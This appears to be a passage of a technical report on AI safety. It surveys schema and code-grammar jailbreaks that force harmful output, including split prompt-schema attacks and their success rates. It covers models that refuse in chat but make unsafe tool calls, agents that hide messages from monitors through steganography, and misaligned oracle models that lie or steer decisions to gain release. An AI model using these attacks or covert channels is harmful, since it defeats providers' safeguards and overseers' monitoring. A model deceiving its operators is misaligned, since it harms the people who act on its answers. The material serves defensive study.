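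Models can also refuse a request in chat but make an unsafe tool call for it, even when no grammar blocks a refusal. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha et al., 2026) tested five open models on 384 harmful requests, first in ordinary chat and then with tools available. The models could still answer in prose, but 10% to 52% of the requests a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. Some of this gap may come from the wording, since the second version of each request named specific tools. Adding safety reminders to the instructions helped some models much more than others. The rate fell from 25% with neutral instructions to 3% with reminders for Gemma 3 27B, and from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B.

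*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) describes models that refuse in their text while making the forbidden tool call. An operator therefore has to test an agent's tool calls, because a written refusal is no evidence that the agent didn't act. More training on written refusals is an unreliable remedy. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), it reduced harmful tool calls in three small trials without harming ordinary use, but two other models stopped calling tools for harmless requests.

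### Attacks through JSON schemas

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested two kinds of attack on 13 models. In the simpler one, the prompt looks harmless and the schema openly contains the harmful request. The other divides the request between the prompt and the schema so that neither looks harmful alone. An attack counted as successful only if it got past any filters and GPT-4o judged that the answer served the harmful purpose.

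Without a schema filter, the divided attack succeeded 94.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 99.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged over five test sets. Its success rates against DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b were between those two. A filter that checked only the schema caught 97.7% of the simpler attacks but only 1.7% of the divided ones.

The divided attack worked less often on weaker models, mainly because they sometimes failed to put the request back together. It succeeded 86.4% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and only 24% of the time on Llama 3 8B. Greater capability therefore doesn't protect a model from this attack, and may make it more vulnerable.

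These figures describe models that their developers have since replaced. By August 2026, OpenAI was recommending GPT-5.6 for new projects, and DeepSeek had moved to its V4 models. Nobody appears to have published a retest of either attack on the newer models. Zhang, Li and colleagues warned OpenAI and Google in early 2025, but they can't see what either company has changed inside its systems. The problem was still unsolved when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The researchers left out Claude because Anthropic's service didn't enforce schemas at the time. It does now, so Claude's resistance to these attacks is also an open question.

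### Attacks through ordinary code grammars

In the attack that Zhang, Lu and Li tested, the user openly asks for malicious code and supplies an ordinary Python grammar. They tried this on ten models with 502 requests from two test sets. They measured how often the answer was harmful and, more strictly, how often the code did what the request asked.

| Models | Harmful answer, no grammar | Harmful answer, grammar | Code did what was asked, no grammar | Code did what was asked, grammar |
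|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five run locally | 54.9% | 81.8% | 36.6% | 54.6% |
| Five run through online services | 22.0% | 67.4% | 11.0% | 36.6% |

Across all ten models, the grammar raised the share of harmful answers by an average of 36 percentage points and the share of code that did what was asked by an average of 22 points. The local models had less room to get worse because they already gave harmful answers to more than half the requests without the grammar. A language model judged the results. In a sample of 100 answers, it agreed with human reviewers 87% of the time on whether an answer was harmful and 85% of the time on whether the code did what was asked.

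GPT-5's rate of harmful answers rose from 32% to 53%, the smallest increase among the five online models. It often complied with the grammar by writing a program that did nothing. But these safe programs always took the same form, so a slightly stricter grammar could exclude them. On one test set, excluding them raised GPT-5's rate from 55.5% to 70.3%.

MiniMax-M2.7, a 2026 model, has the same weakness as the models from 2025. On the same test set, the ordinary grammar raised its rate from 20.3% to 85.5%.

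### Keeping a refusal valid

An operator can avoid forcing a harmful answer by including a refusal among the permitted ones. In the refund schema, "escalate" can serve as the refusal. *When Choices Become Risks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 300 multiple-choice questions in which every listed answer was harmful. In Chinese, the model gave harmful help 1% of the time when asked the questions without the list, and 31% of the time when asked to pick an answer and explain why.

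They then added a fifth answer, a refusal, to the English questions. The table shows how often each model gave harmful help.

| Model | Harmful answers only | Refusal added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0% | 64.7% |

The researchers didn't count a bare option letter as harmful help, so we can learn little from these rates about a service that returns only a letter. A user could still learn from a letter which of four harmful methods the model picks as best. The researchers had three models, including GPT-5, write harder questions in Chinese. GPT-5's rate reached 82.7% on the questions it had written, but the researchers didn't test the refusal option on any of the harder questions.

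Llama chose the new refusal option only 2% of the time. It refused in its own words another 33.3% of the time, which it could do because the prompt only asked it to choose from the list. An engine that enforced the list would have blocked those refusals, so an operator should check that its model uses the refusal option before turning on enforcement.

Training can help. Chen, Wu and colleagues trained Llama on 210 harmful questions with refusals and 210 harmless ones with ordinary answers. On 60 new harmful questions, its rate of harmful help fell from 65% to zero, and it refused none of 60 harmless ones. An earlier version trained only on the refusals had refused harmless questions too, apparently because it had learned to reject the multiple-choice format itself.

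A user who writes the schema can leave out the refusal option, so the provider has to supply one that the user can't remove. OpenAI's separate refusal field and Anthropic's rule that a refusal overrides the schema both do this. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest building the same protection into the engine by reserving refusal tokens that no user's grammar can block. The valid outputs would then be *L(G)* ∪ *R*, meaning everything the grammar allows plus the refusals.

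But allowing refusals helps only if the model actually refuses. When OpenAI launched its strict mode in 2024, it said models could still refuse unsafe requests, but the attacks on GPT-5 worked anyway.

### Checking prompts, schemas and answers

A filter that checks only the prompt will miss a request in the schema. The filter also has to check field names, because the model reads them too. OpenAI advises developers to use clear names and descriptions to get better answers, and *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) treats field names as a way to instruct a model. OpenAI allows up to 120,000 characters of names and permitted values in one schema, which leaves plenty of room to hide a request.

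Zhang, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o check the prompt and schema together before another copy of GPT-4o received them. It caught 24.2% of the divided attacks, so 75.8% still succeeded. Llama Guard, a filter from Meta, caught 28.6% when it read both parts, and OpenAI's moderation service caught 0.2%. These results are for GPT-4o only, so they shouldn't be compared directly with the higher rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

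The checker and the target were the same model, so the checker could presumably work out the request, but it didn't do so reliably when asked to judge the input. Its detection rate fell to 5.3% when the two parts arrived in separate requests within one conversation. The provider could check the whole conversation every time, but this would be slow and expensive for long conversations.

Checking the answer removes the need to find a hidden request, because by then the model has often written the harmful content in plain words. Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* describes classifiers that read Claude's output as it is generated and can stop it. OpenAI's service can also halt when the output contains restricted content, which may leave an incomplete JSON object. These checks run outside the model, so a grammar can't block them.

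A harmful answer can look exactly like an example in a legitimate safety audit, as Zhang, Li and colleagues point out. A checker given only the output must therefore block both or allow both. Checking the request and the answer together gives the checker more information, though an attacker can invent a legitimate purpose.

### Limiting who may supply a grammar

An operator can prevent these attacks on its own product by not letting customers supply schemas. If customers need a choice of formats, the operator can write a few and let them pick one. The operator also has to treat schemas from outside tools as untrusted, since whoever runs the tool would otherwise have the same control as a user who writes the grammar.

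Providers have a harder choice because programmers need to write schemas for their own products, but providers can at least limit what a schema may express. Anthropic forbids objects that contain objects of the same kind, so a customer can't use a schema there to enforce a full programming language, in which statements can contain other statements to any depth. According to Zhang, Lu and Li, OpenAI and the hosting company Fireworks AI both let customers supply grammars. A provider could offer grammars only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked, while leaving simple schemas open to everyone.

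None of this restrains someone who runs a model on their own computer. That person controls the engine and can turn off any filter, so the remaining protection has to come from the model's training.

### Training for when prose is blocked

One existing method, Circuit Breakers, trains a model to disrupt its own internal activity when it starts to produce something harmful. When Zhang, Li and colleagues tested it on Llama 3 8B with 50 harmful requests, it cut the success rate of the simpler schema attack from 84% to 32%, with little effect on the model's ability to fill in ordinary schemas. But when the researchers combined that attack with a conventional jailbreak in the prompt, 78% of attempts still succeeded. The grammar also prevents the model from ending its answer early.

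CodeShield, the defence that Zhang, Lu and Li propose, gives the model something safe to write when it can't refuse in prose. It teaches this order of preference for malicious requests:

```
refusal in prose  >  harmless code  >  harmful code
```

The model should refuse when it can write prose. If a grammar prevents it from refusing, the next choice is honeypot code, the researchers' term for harmless, working code that has nothing to do with the request.

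They started with 2,000 requests for malicious code. For each one, they collected a written refusal, a harmful answer the model had given while constrained by a grammar, and five pieces of ordinary code picked at random from a public collection. They paired the refusal with each piece of ordinary code, marking the refusal as preferred, and paired each piece of ordinary code with the harmful answer, marking the ordinary code as preferred. This made ten pairs per request, or 20,000 in all.

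The training method, direct preference optimization, compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before training:

```
score of an answer = β × log(probability now / probability before)
loss for a pair    = −log σ(score of preferred answer − score of other answer)
```

The setting β scales the scores, and σ turns the difference between them into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the other.

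The researchers compared CodeShield with the same kind of training in which the preferred answers were only written refusals. Each cell below gives the percentage of malicious requests that led to a harmful answer, first without a grammar and then with an ordinary Python grammar.

| Model | No extra training | Written refusals only | CodeShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 28.4 / 83.1 | 5.4 / 77.4 | 2.1 / 5.6 |
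| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.9 / 84.3 | 34.3 / 45.5 | 22.6 / 5.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.5 / 66.7 | 9.5 / 46.6 | 4.8 / 7.9 |

The first row shows most clearly why written refusals are not enough. Training Qwen2.5-Coder on written refusals made it much safer in ordinary use but barely helped once the grammar blocked prose, whereas CodeShield worked in both cases.

The harmless code is varied to stop users from excluding it as they could exclude GPT-5's empty program. A grammar that ruled out every harmless example would also rule out much of what a malicious program needs. To test this, the researchers had another model study each answer and tighten the grammar over ten rounds. The highest attack success rate on any model and test set was still low, at 12.6%, but in one case the rate more than doubled, from 3.3% to 8.6%. The researchers scored only the last round's answer, whereas a real attacker could keep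 the best of the ten.

CodeShield had mixed effects on ordinary programming. The average share of tasks solved on the first attempt fell from 68.6% to 66.9% for Qwen2.5-Coder and from 53.7% to 46.9% for Llama. It rose from 49.3% to 51.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, perhaps because the training also included 40,000 ordinary coding tasks.

Another likely side effect is that refusals become harder to notice. If the model mistakes a security engineer's legitimate request for a malicious one, the engineer's program will receive valid code that does something unrelated. Nothing in the output marks it as a refusal, so only testing what the code does would catch the problem. The study measured scores on standard programming tasks, which don't show how often this would happen.

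Zhang, Lu and Li tested CodeShield only on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and only with code grammars. A JSON schema would need a different kind of harmless answer, and a short enum may not allow any. Someone who has downloaded the weights could also remove the safe behaviour with further training, as earlier researchers have done with ordinary refusals.

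## Hidden messages inside valid outputs

An output can fit its schema, give the right answer and still carry a second message that only its intended reader can find. Suppose the refund assistant adds a short note to each decision, and a courier company's AI agent reads the notes to arrange collections. The assistant could describe each parcel correctly while choosing words that signal to the courier's agent whether the customer's record mentions a disability. The shop's employees would see nothing unusual in the notes.

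### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can use someone else's program to process confidential data without the program leaking that data to the program's owner. If the program does its job badly, the customer has the wrong results as evidence, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

In Lampson's best-known example, a program could encode a customer's data in the amount on the bill, because the program's owner has to receive a copy. Restricting the form of the bill reduces the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". To eliminate the leak, Lampson proposed that the customer calculate the bill from published prices, and that the service reject the job if it disagrees with the amount. The program then has no control over what its owner reads. Lampson called this masking, and compared it to the purchase orders that companies already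 use.

The bill is meant to carry information, but a covert channel uses something that isn't, such as the program's effect on the computer's speed, which another program can measure. Lampson noted that a suitable code will get the data through however small the effect is, though perhaps very slowly. Closing such a channel may require deliberately slowing the program down. Lampson's less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage and limit the channel's capacity.

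### Prisoners and wardens

Steganography, hiding a message inside output that looks ordinary, is much older than computers. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) traces its scientific study to the prisoners' problem, which Gus Simmons posed in 1983. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but all their letters pass through a warden, who will put them in solitary confinement if he detects a secret message. They have to hide their plans in letters that look innocent.

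The story represented a problem that was then classified. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to put sensors in each other's nuclear facilities to report facts such as the number of missiles, but not their location. Each side had to make sure the other's equipment couldn't secretly transmit more than it was supposed to report. A developer who restricts an untrusted model's output has much the same task.

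A passive warden reads the letters and raises the alarm if something looks wrong, while an active warden changes them. Anderson and Petitcolas mention an example of an active warden, a postal censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram. The reply asked, "is father dead or deceased?" The change had kept the meaning but removed whatever the exact word was supposed to signal.

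### How much an ordinary output can hide

A sender can hide a message in any choice that doesn't affect the task. For example, if the shop's software ignores the order of the schema's five fields, the spacing and the last two decimal places of the parcel's weight, the sender can use all three to carry information. If four standard phrases mean the same thing, the sender can also use the choice between them.

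| Choice left to the sender | Options | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the five fields | 120 | 6.9 |
| Two unused decimal places | 100 | 6.6 |
| A space or no space after each of five colons | 32 | 5 |
| One of four equivalent phrases | 4 | 2 |

Together these choices carry about 20 bits, compared with 1.58 for the refund decision itself.

A sender who uses them freely may attract attention, because an honest assistant rarely puts its fields in a strange order. To stay undetectable, the sender has to use each option exactly as often as an honest one would. The limit is then the entropy of ordinary output, which measures how unpredictable it is. If *p(z)* is the probability that an honest sender produces message *z*, then:

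```
hidden bits per message ≤ H

H = the sum of p(z) × log2(1 / p(z)) over all messages z
```

The amount of information a message can carry is limited by how unpredictable it is to its reader. If honest notes end with "Regards" 80% of the time and "Best wishes" 20% of the time, the ending has an entropy of 0.72 bits. If they always end with "Regards", the entropy is zero, and any other ending stands out.

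Free text leaves far more room for hidden messages. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) puts the entropy of typical messages between agents at several bits per token. At 3 bits per token, a 200-token note could hide up to 600 bits. That is enough for a name and address, though only about a fifth of what the note could carry if nobody were watching. Rinberg and colleagues point out that the best methods for language models hide almost as many bits as the entropy of the response, so senders can get close to this limit.

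These figures assume a warden who knows exactly what ordinary output looks like. A real warden has to estimate this, so the sender can hide somewhat more data at first. Anderson and Petitcolas explain that the estimate improves as the warden sees more messages, so the rate at which the sender can safely hide data falls. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) applies the same trade-off to AI agents, which can make their hidden messages harder to detect only by sending less. But an agent can also hide data in the timing of its messages and its choice of tools, and it can change its behaviour as it goes, so a warden must model much more than the text of a letter.

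### What a monitor can't see

*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) studies a passive monitor with unusually good information. It monitors an assistant that can read private files on a user's device and sends routine tasks to an agent in the cloud. The monitor is given every message and the exact frequency with which an honest assistant would send each one. It isn't shown the private record behind a particular message, because that would itself disclose private data.

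A monitor that checks only how often each output appears can provably miss a leak completely. Suppose honest notes end with "Regards" or "Best wishes" at random, half the time each, and half of all customers have a certain private attribute. An assistant that picks the ending according to the attribute produces the same mixture of endings, so the monitor detects nothing, although every note now reveals the attribute. Checking that the assistant does its task correctly doesn't help either, because the notes are still correct.

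Outputs that match the statistics of honest messages can still leak extra information unless, once the task is known, there is nothing private left to reveal or the honest message is completely fixed. A developer usually can't remove the private data because the assistant needs some of it, so the remaining option is to fix the message.

Pandey and colleagues also had a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, sort invented incident reports into 16 routes while secretly conveying one private bit through its messages. A receiver recovered the bit in all 8,192 test rounds, and routing accuracy was 98.6%, compared with 98.9% for the honest version.

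Generic monitors, which checked the format, the wording or how surprising the text was, did no better than chance. A monitor designed around the exact hiding method did much better when it could check 16 messages at a time, ranking a leaking batch as more suspicious than an honest one 97% of the time. Against a second method, whose messages were statistically closer to honest ones, the rate fell to 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

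The researchers put the leak into the software that ran the model, as an attacker who had taken over the device might. So the experiment is good evidence about monitors, but it doesn't show that a model would leak information this way on its own.

### Rewriting each message

Canonical form, the single agreed way of writing each meaning, can also remove the choices that could hide a message. In the routing experiment, ordinary software sat between the sender and the receiver and did three things:

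1. It read each message with the same parser as the receiver, which looks only for the type of fault and its severity.
2. It wrote a fixed text for that combination, or the single word "REJECT" if the message was invalid.
3. It passed on the new text and discarded the original.

The software did not need access to the private record or information about how the sender was hiding data. It acted as an active warden, stricter than the telegram censor, who replaced one natural phrase with another. It let only 17 different messages reach the receiver, each with a different meaning to the receiver.

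The receiver had always used only those two fields, so its decisions stayed the same, including the wrong ones. The researchers confirmed this in 57,344 comparisons. The receiver's success rate at recovering the private bit fell from 100% to 49.95%.

The rewriting also stopped accidental leaks of certain administrative details, because the canonical text has no place for them. The researchers had told the honest model not to mention these details, but 18.8% of its messages contained at least one.

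### Why so little gets through

A result of 49.95% shows that one way of reading the hidden bit stopped working. Pandey and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to every possible way of reading it. Let ε be the routing-error rate, the share of canonical messages that don't match the correct route. The argument has four steps:

1. When the model routes an incident correctly, the correct route completely determines the canonical message. Someone who already knows the route learns nothing else from it.
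2. The message can therefore depend on the private bit only through routing errors. The model made 115 errors in 8,192 rounds, so ε is 1.4%.
3. The bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 on every route, so a guess based on the correct route alone is right half the time. A guess based on the actual message can differ from it only when there is an error. Its success rate must lie between 48.6% and 51.4%.
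4. The information that the message gives about the bit is at most twice the error rate:

```
information about the bit ≤ 2ε = 2 × 0.014 = 0.028 bits per message
```

The factor of two appears because a correct answer can also reveal the private bit. For example, a sender that makes 14 errors in 1,000 incidents could concentrate them all on a few routes that have 28 incidents between them. On those routes, it would misroute the 14 incidents whose private bit is 1 and correctly route the 14 whose bit is 0. A receiver who knows the correct routes could then read the bit in all 28 cases, which is 28 bits in 1,000 messages, or 0.028 bits per message. No other arrangement of 14 errors reveals more about the bit.

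At 95% confidence, the true error rate could be as high as 1.64%, which raises the limit to 0.033 bits. The limit holds even if the sender and receiver share a secret key, because a key can change how the receiver interprets the errors but can't create more of them.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- **The sender can't bypass or alter the rewriting software.** In the courier example, the shop would have to run it outside the system that runs the model.
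- **The receiver needs only fixed fields.** If the courier's agent has to read a free-text description of the damage, no short list of canonical messages can replace it.
- **The private fact is unrelated to the correct answer.** If most incidents on one route come from the same hospital, a correctly routed message already reveals something about its source. The limit covers only what the message adds to the correct route.
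- **The error rate stays low.** A sender can leak more by making more mistakes, so the operator has to keep checking a sample of its answers.

The last of these is easier to meet than it sounds, because checking whether an incident went to the right place is much simpler than finding a code hidden in the wording of a note. The limit covers only the content of messages, not their timing.

### What adds up over many messages

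Small leaks can add up over many messages. Suppose the sender wants to reveal one fact about a customer, and every message concerns that customer. The same argument, applied to the whole series, limits the leak to 2ε per message, so the total limit reaches one bit after 36 messages. From then on, the bound no longer rules out that the receiver knows the fact.

A sender with a whole file to leak can get more out of each error, since it can choose which wrong route to use as well as when to make a mistake. Pandey and colleagues give a second limit that covers everything in the private record and doesn't assume a balanced bit. If *K* is the number of canonical messages, then:

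```
information about the record ≤ h(ε) + ε × log2(K − 1)

h(ε) = ε × log2(1/ε) + (1 − ε) × log2(1/(1 − ε))
```

The first term covers whether an error occurs, and the second covers which of the 16 wrong messages the sender picks. At the measured error rate, the total is 0.163 bits per message, nearly six times the limit for the single bit. Over 10,000 messages, that is 1,630 bits, or about 200 characters of plain text. If the sender didn't have to route anything correctly, its choice among the 17 canonical messages could carry about 41,000 bits over the same number of messages.

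Improving the model's accuracy therefore reduces how much it can leak. If the error rate halved to 0.7%, the second limit would fall to about 0.09 bits.

Without canonical form, the amount of information a sender can leak while hiding it perfectly can grow faster than the number of notes it sends. Suppose honest notes use one phrase two-thirds of the time and another the rest of the time. Without changing those proportions, a sender can reveal at most 0.459 bits about a balanced yes-or-no fact in a single note. In two notes, it can reveal 1.394 bits about two such facts, about three times as much, if it knows both facts before writing the first note. A developer who tested only single notes would therefore underestimate the leak.

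Whether a slow leak is acceptable depends on how long the secret stays valuable. A customer's medical history stays sensitive for much longer than stolen model weights stay useful.

### The choice of answer

Putting an output in canonical form doesn't change the answer itself, so the choice of answer can still carry a hidden message. The refund assistant's "approve", "reject" and "escalate" are already in canonical form, and each decision can carry up to log2 3 bits. Replacing "approve" with another answer would change what happens to the customer.

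In the routing experiment, every incident had one correct route, so a sender could encode a message in its choice of route only by making errors, which a misaligned model might do deliberately. Many real decisions have more than one defensible answer. Suppose the shop handles 10,000 claims, and in 1,000 of them a careful employee could reasonably either approve or escalate. The assistant could convey up to 1,000 bits through those claims without making a mistake, and no check of its accuracy would reveal the message.

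The shop could reduce this freedom by writing a more detailed refund policy, or by having ordinary software settle borderline claims by a fixed rule. This is close to Lampson's masking, where the customer calculates the bill. But the shop would lose the model's judgement in the cases where it wanted that judgement most.

A limit on the number of bits may not limit the damage either. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that Lampson's approach worked partly because an ordinary program has no reason to pick out the most harmful part of a file. A capable model can do so, and another model with similar knowledge may expect the same choice. The two can then agree on a subject without using the channel, so one bit is enough to reveal whether someone has a particular diagnosis or is likely to default on a loan.

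According to Schroeder de Witt, a capacity limit also limits harm only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The sender doesn't choose strategically what to leak.
- The sender and receiver have too little shared understanding to settle on a harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is less than the entropy of the most harmful fact.

The third condition is easy to meet when the harm comes from losing a large amount of data, such as a full customer database, but much harder for a rare attribute. A diagnosis that affects 1% of customers has an entropy of 0.08 bits, which is less than the 0.163 bits that the second limit allows in one canonical message. The note is a theoretical argument and doesn't measure how often two models would settle on the same fact. But a developer can't safely assume they wouldn't, so the most sensitive facts are best kept out of the model's input if the task doesn't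 need them.

### Measuring a hidden message by its effects

Comparing a message with ordinary ones requires knowing what ordinary ones look like, but nobody has a reliable sample of models' written reasoning that is known to contain nothing hidden. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a definition of steganography based on what readers can do with a message.

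They compare two readers. The receiver may know how to decode the message, while the sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. A tester gives both the same task, with and without the message, and measures how much it improves each one's score:

```
gain             = score with the message − score without it
steganographic gap = receiver's gain − sentinel's gain
normalised gap     = steganographic gap / receiver's gain
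```

For example, the shop could ask both models to tell from a note whether a customer's record mentions a disability. Suppose both are right 50% of the time without the note. With it, the courier's agent is right 90% of the time and the sentinel 60%. Their gains are 40 and 10 percentage points, so the gap is 30 points. The normalised gap is 30/40, or 0.75, which means that three-quarters of the useful information in the note is available only to the courier's agent.

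Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on hidden messages they had created. In one test, they trained models to use code words while tracking a series of coin flips. The normalised gap was 0.92 when the sentinel could decode none of the four code words, 0.29 when it could decode two, and about zero when it was the same model as the receiver. In another test, a model's summaries of loan applications signalled the right decision through a positive or negative tone. There was no positive gap, because the sentinel could use the tone as well as the receiver could. The measure therefore distinguishes signals that are hidden from the sentinel from those that are only left unstated.

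The shop could use the same test to check its canonical form. If the courier's agent can identify the private fact from the original notes but not from the rewritten ones, the wording was revealing it. If the agent can still identify the fact from the rewritten notes, the choice of answer is revealing it. The shop can run this test because it holds the private records, which the monitor in Pandey and colleagues' study did not have.

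The test also requires running the receiver in a controlled setting, which the courier company might not allow. It finds only what the tester looks for. When Anwar and colleagues encoded the words but not the numbers in a model's reasoning, the gap was close to zero on the task of solving the original problems, but large on the task of spotting remarks about being tested. A receiver could also hide its ability by doing badly on purpose, or wait to act on the message until after the test.

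A positive gap can also arise because the sentinel is a weaker model than the receiver, so it doesn't prove that anyone hid anything. Anwar and colleagues suggest repeating the test with several sentinels of different ability. If even the strongest sentinel can't use information that the receiver can use, a deliberate code becomes a more likely explanation.

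## Narrow answers from a model with its own aims

A misaligned model can gain influence through a narrow answer without a hidden code or an accomplice. People ask it questions because they intend to act on the replies, so the model can advance its aims by choosing which reply to give.

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined a proposal to make a very capable AI safe by letting it only answer questions. They called such a system an Oracle AI and concluded that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges.

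*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes the main difficulty. It assumes that an oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and can affect the world only through its answers. It also assumes that at least one possible answer would get people to release the oracle, perhaps by tricking or bribing them, and that release earns the oracle its highest reward. An oracle that can write anything will then give that answer, whatever the question. The paper proposes two designs meant to be safe even under these assumptions.

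### The low-bandwidth oracle

A low-bandwidth oracle has to choose from a short list of answers, and its operators don't believe any of them could lead to the oracle's release. The shortest useful list contains only "yes" and "no". Alternatively, the operators could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

The oracle would still prefer the answer that frees it, but that answer isn't on the list. The best it can do is earn the reward for a good answer. Suppose it has to name the company whose shares will do best over the next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest this reward:

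```
reward = (N − rank) / (N − 1)

N    = number of companies on the list
rank = the chosen company's actual place, with 1 for the best
```

The best company earns a reward of 1 and the worst earns 0.

The reward also has to be episodic, meaning the oracle maximizes only the reward for its current answer. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together.

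The list blocks forbidden answers whatever the model's aims are. The reward is a weaker safeguard, because it gives the model a reason to choose the right answer only if it aims to get the reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that it does, but a misaligned model may have learned other aims in training.

### The counterfactual oracle

A counterfactual oracle can give answers of any length, but it earns a reward only when nobody reads them. Each question takes three steps:

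1. The oracle answers, and a random draw decides whether to hide the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call hiding it an erasure, and it happens only occasionally.
2. After an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits for the real outcome, scores the answer and rewards the oracle.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the software shuts it down. Only then do people read the answer.

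The score comes from a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives a forecaster the best average score when it reports what it really expects. One such rule penalises the squared error.

Under this design, the oracle gains nothing by manipulating people, because it can be rewarded only when nobody reads its answer. If people do read the answer, the reward is already fixed at zero. The oracle therefore does best by predicting what will happen if its answer stays hidden.

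A prediction can be wrong once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. When a forecast was published, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would otherwise have made 6, publishing a forecast of 6 raised its profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. To be right after publication, it would have had to forecast 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

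Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such answers describe a world in which they stay hidden, which isn't the world of anyone who reads them. This hardly matters for a weather forecast, but it matters a great deal for a forecast about a company whose investors read it.

The design also depends on what people do after an erasure. They will probably still want an answer, and Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, expect them to ask again in different words. The first oracle would then be predicting a world where people read the second answer. The same thing can happen when two companies ask their own oracles about the price of computer chips. Each oracle predicts a world where its own forecast stays hidden but people read the other's, so forecasts can again influence what they predict.

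Readers discussing the post *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* raised a more basic doubt about whether the automated scoring system can withstand manipulation by a very intelligent oracle. Nobody may look at the hidden answers to check.

For a model with unknown aims, the counterfactual design is the weaker of the two, because its safety depends entirely on the model aiming for the reward. A model with a different aim can write anything, and people will read nearly all of it.

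### From few bits to little influence

The case for trusting a misaligned model with a narrow channel goes like this:

1. A model that only answers questions can do serious harm only by persuading people or by giving them a plan whose purpose they don't see.
2. Persuasion and hidden plans take many bits.
3. Only a few bits leave the system.
4. The model therefore has little influence.

The claim that persuasion takes many bits is reasonable, since the word "yes" can't contain an argument. The other two premises are less secure.

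### A yes or no on deployment

Suppose the shop asks a model whether to deploy a new payment system. The model has identified a flaw in the system that would let another AI system move the shop's money, and it aims to let that happen. It answers "yes", and the shop deploys the payment system.

The model output only one bit. It didn't have to persuade anyone or supply a plan, because the shop had already decided to act on the answer. The premise that serious harm requires persuasion or a hidden plan is therefore false.

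A deliberately wrong answer can also pass for an honest mistake. Suppose a careful human reviewer gets 5 of every 100 such questions wrong. A model that answers 99 routine questions correctly and lies about the payment system has a better record than the reviewer. High average accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model is truthful about the most important decision.

One reader of *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* suggested a limit on the damage. Even a model that knows every consequence can only choose between two futures, which at worst doubles the chance of a bad one. This is true in comparison with a coin toss:

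```
risk with a coin toss     = (a + b) / 2
risk if the model chooses = the larger of a and b, which is at most a + b

a, b = the chance of a bad outcome after each answer
```

If deployment carries a 20% risk of serious loss and waiting carries none, deciding by coin toss gives a 10% risk and following a malicious model's answer gives 20%. But the shop wouldn't normally decide by coin toss. If its engineers would have waited without the model, following its answer raises the risk from zero to 20%.

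### A long series of small answers

Now suppose the shop's engineers design the payment system themselves but ask the model at 40 points which of two options is better. Each answer is one bit, and both options are always reasonable.

Only a few bits leave the system with each answer, but that is misleading about the project as a whole because the bits add up. Forty bits can distinguish about 1.1 trillion designs. As text, they would hold only five characters, far too few to describe a payment system, but the model doesn't have to describe one. The engineers write out the options, and the model only has to choose among them. Its choices could steer the engineers towards a design with a flaw that no single choice reveals.

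Dividing the questions among several models may not help. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of operators who trust any message of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits to answer. The operators ask one model for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If they can't check the first half before they get the second, each model can supply half of a dangerous message.

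Episodic rewards don't prevent this. If the first oracle's reward is still undecided when the second one answers, both can earn more by getting released. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore consider the method safe only if the operators can check the first half and settle the first oracle's reward before they run the second oracle.

When a single model answers every question, as in the shop's project, episodic rewards are meant to remove its incentive to plan across answers. Rubi and Johannes think many training methods might produce an oracle that considers each answer separately by default. But they don't think developers can rely on this, and they don't know how to make it more likely.

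### An answer that makes itself true

In the deployment example, the model lied. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a case where a model can cause harm while telling the truth. A newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, in which many customers withdraw their money at once. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw theirs. If *p* is the published probability, then:

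```
chance of a run = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)
```

The last column of the table gives the average penalty under a scoring rule that squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where a run counts as 1 and no run as 0.

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

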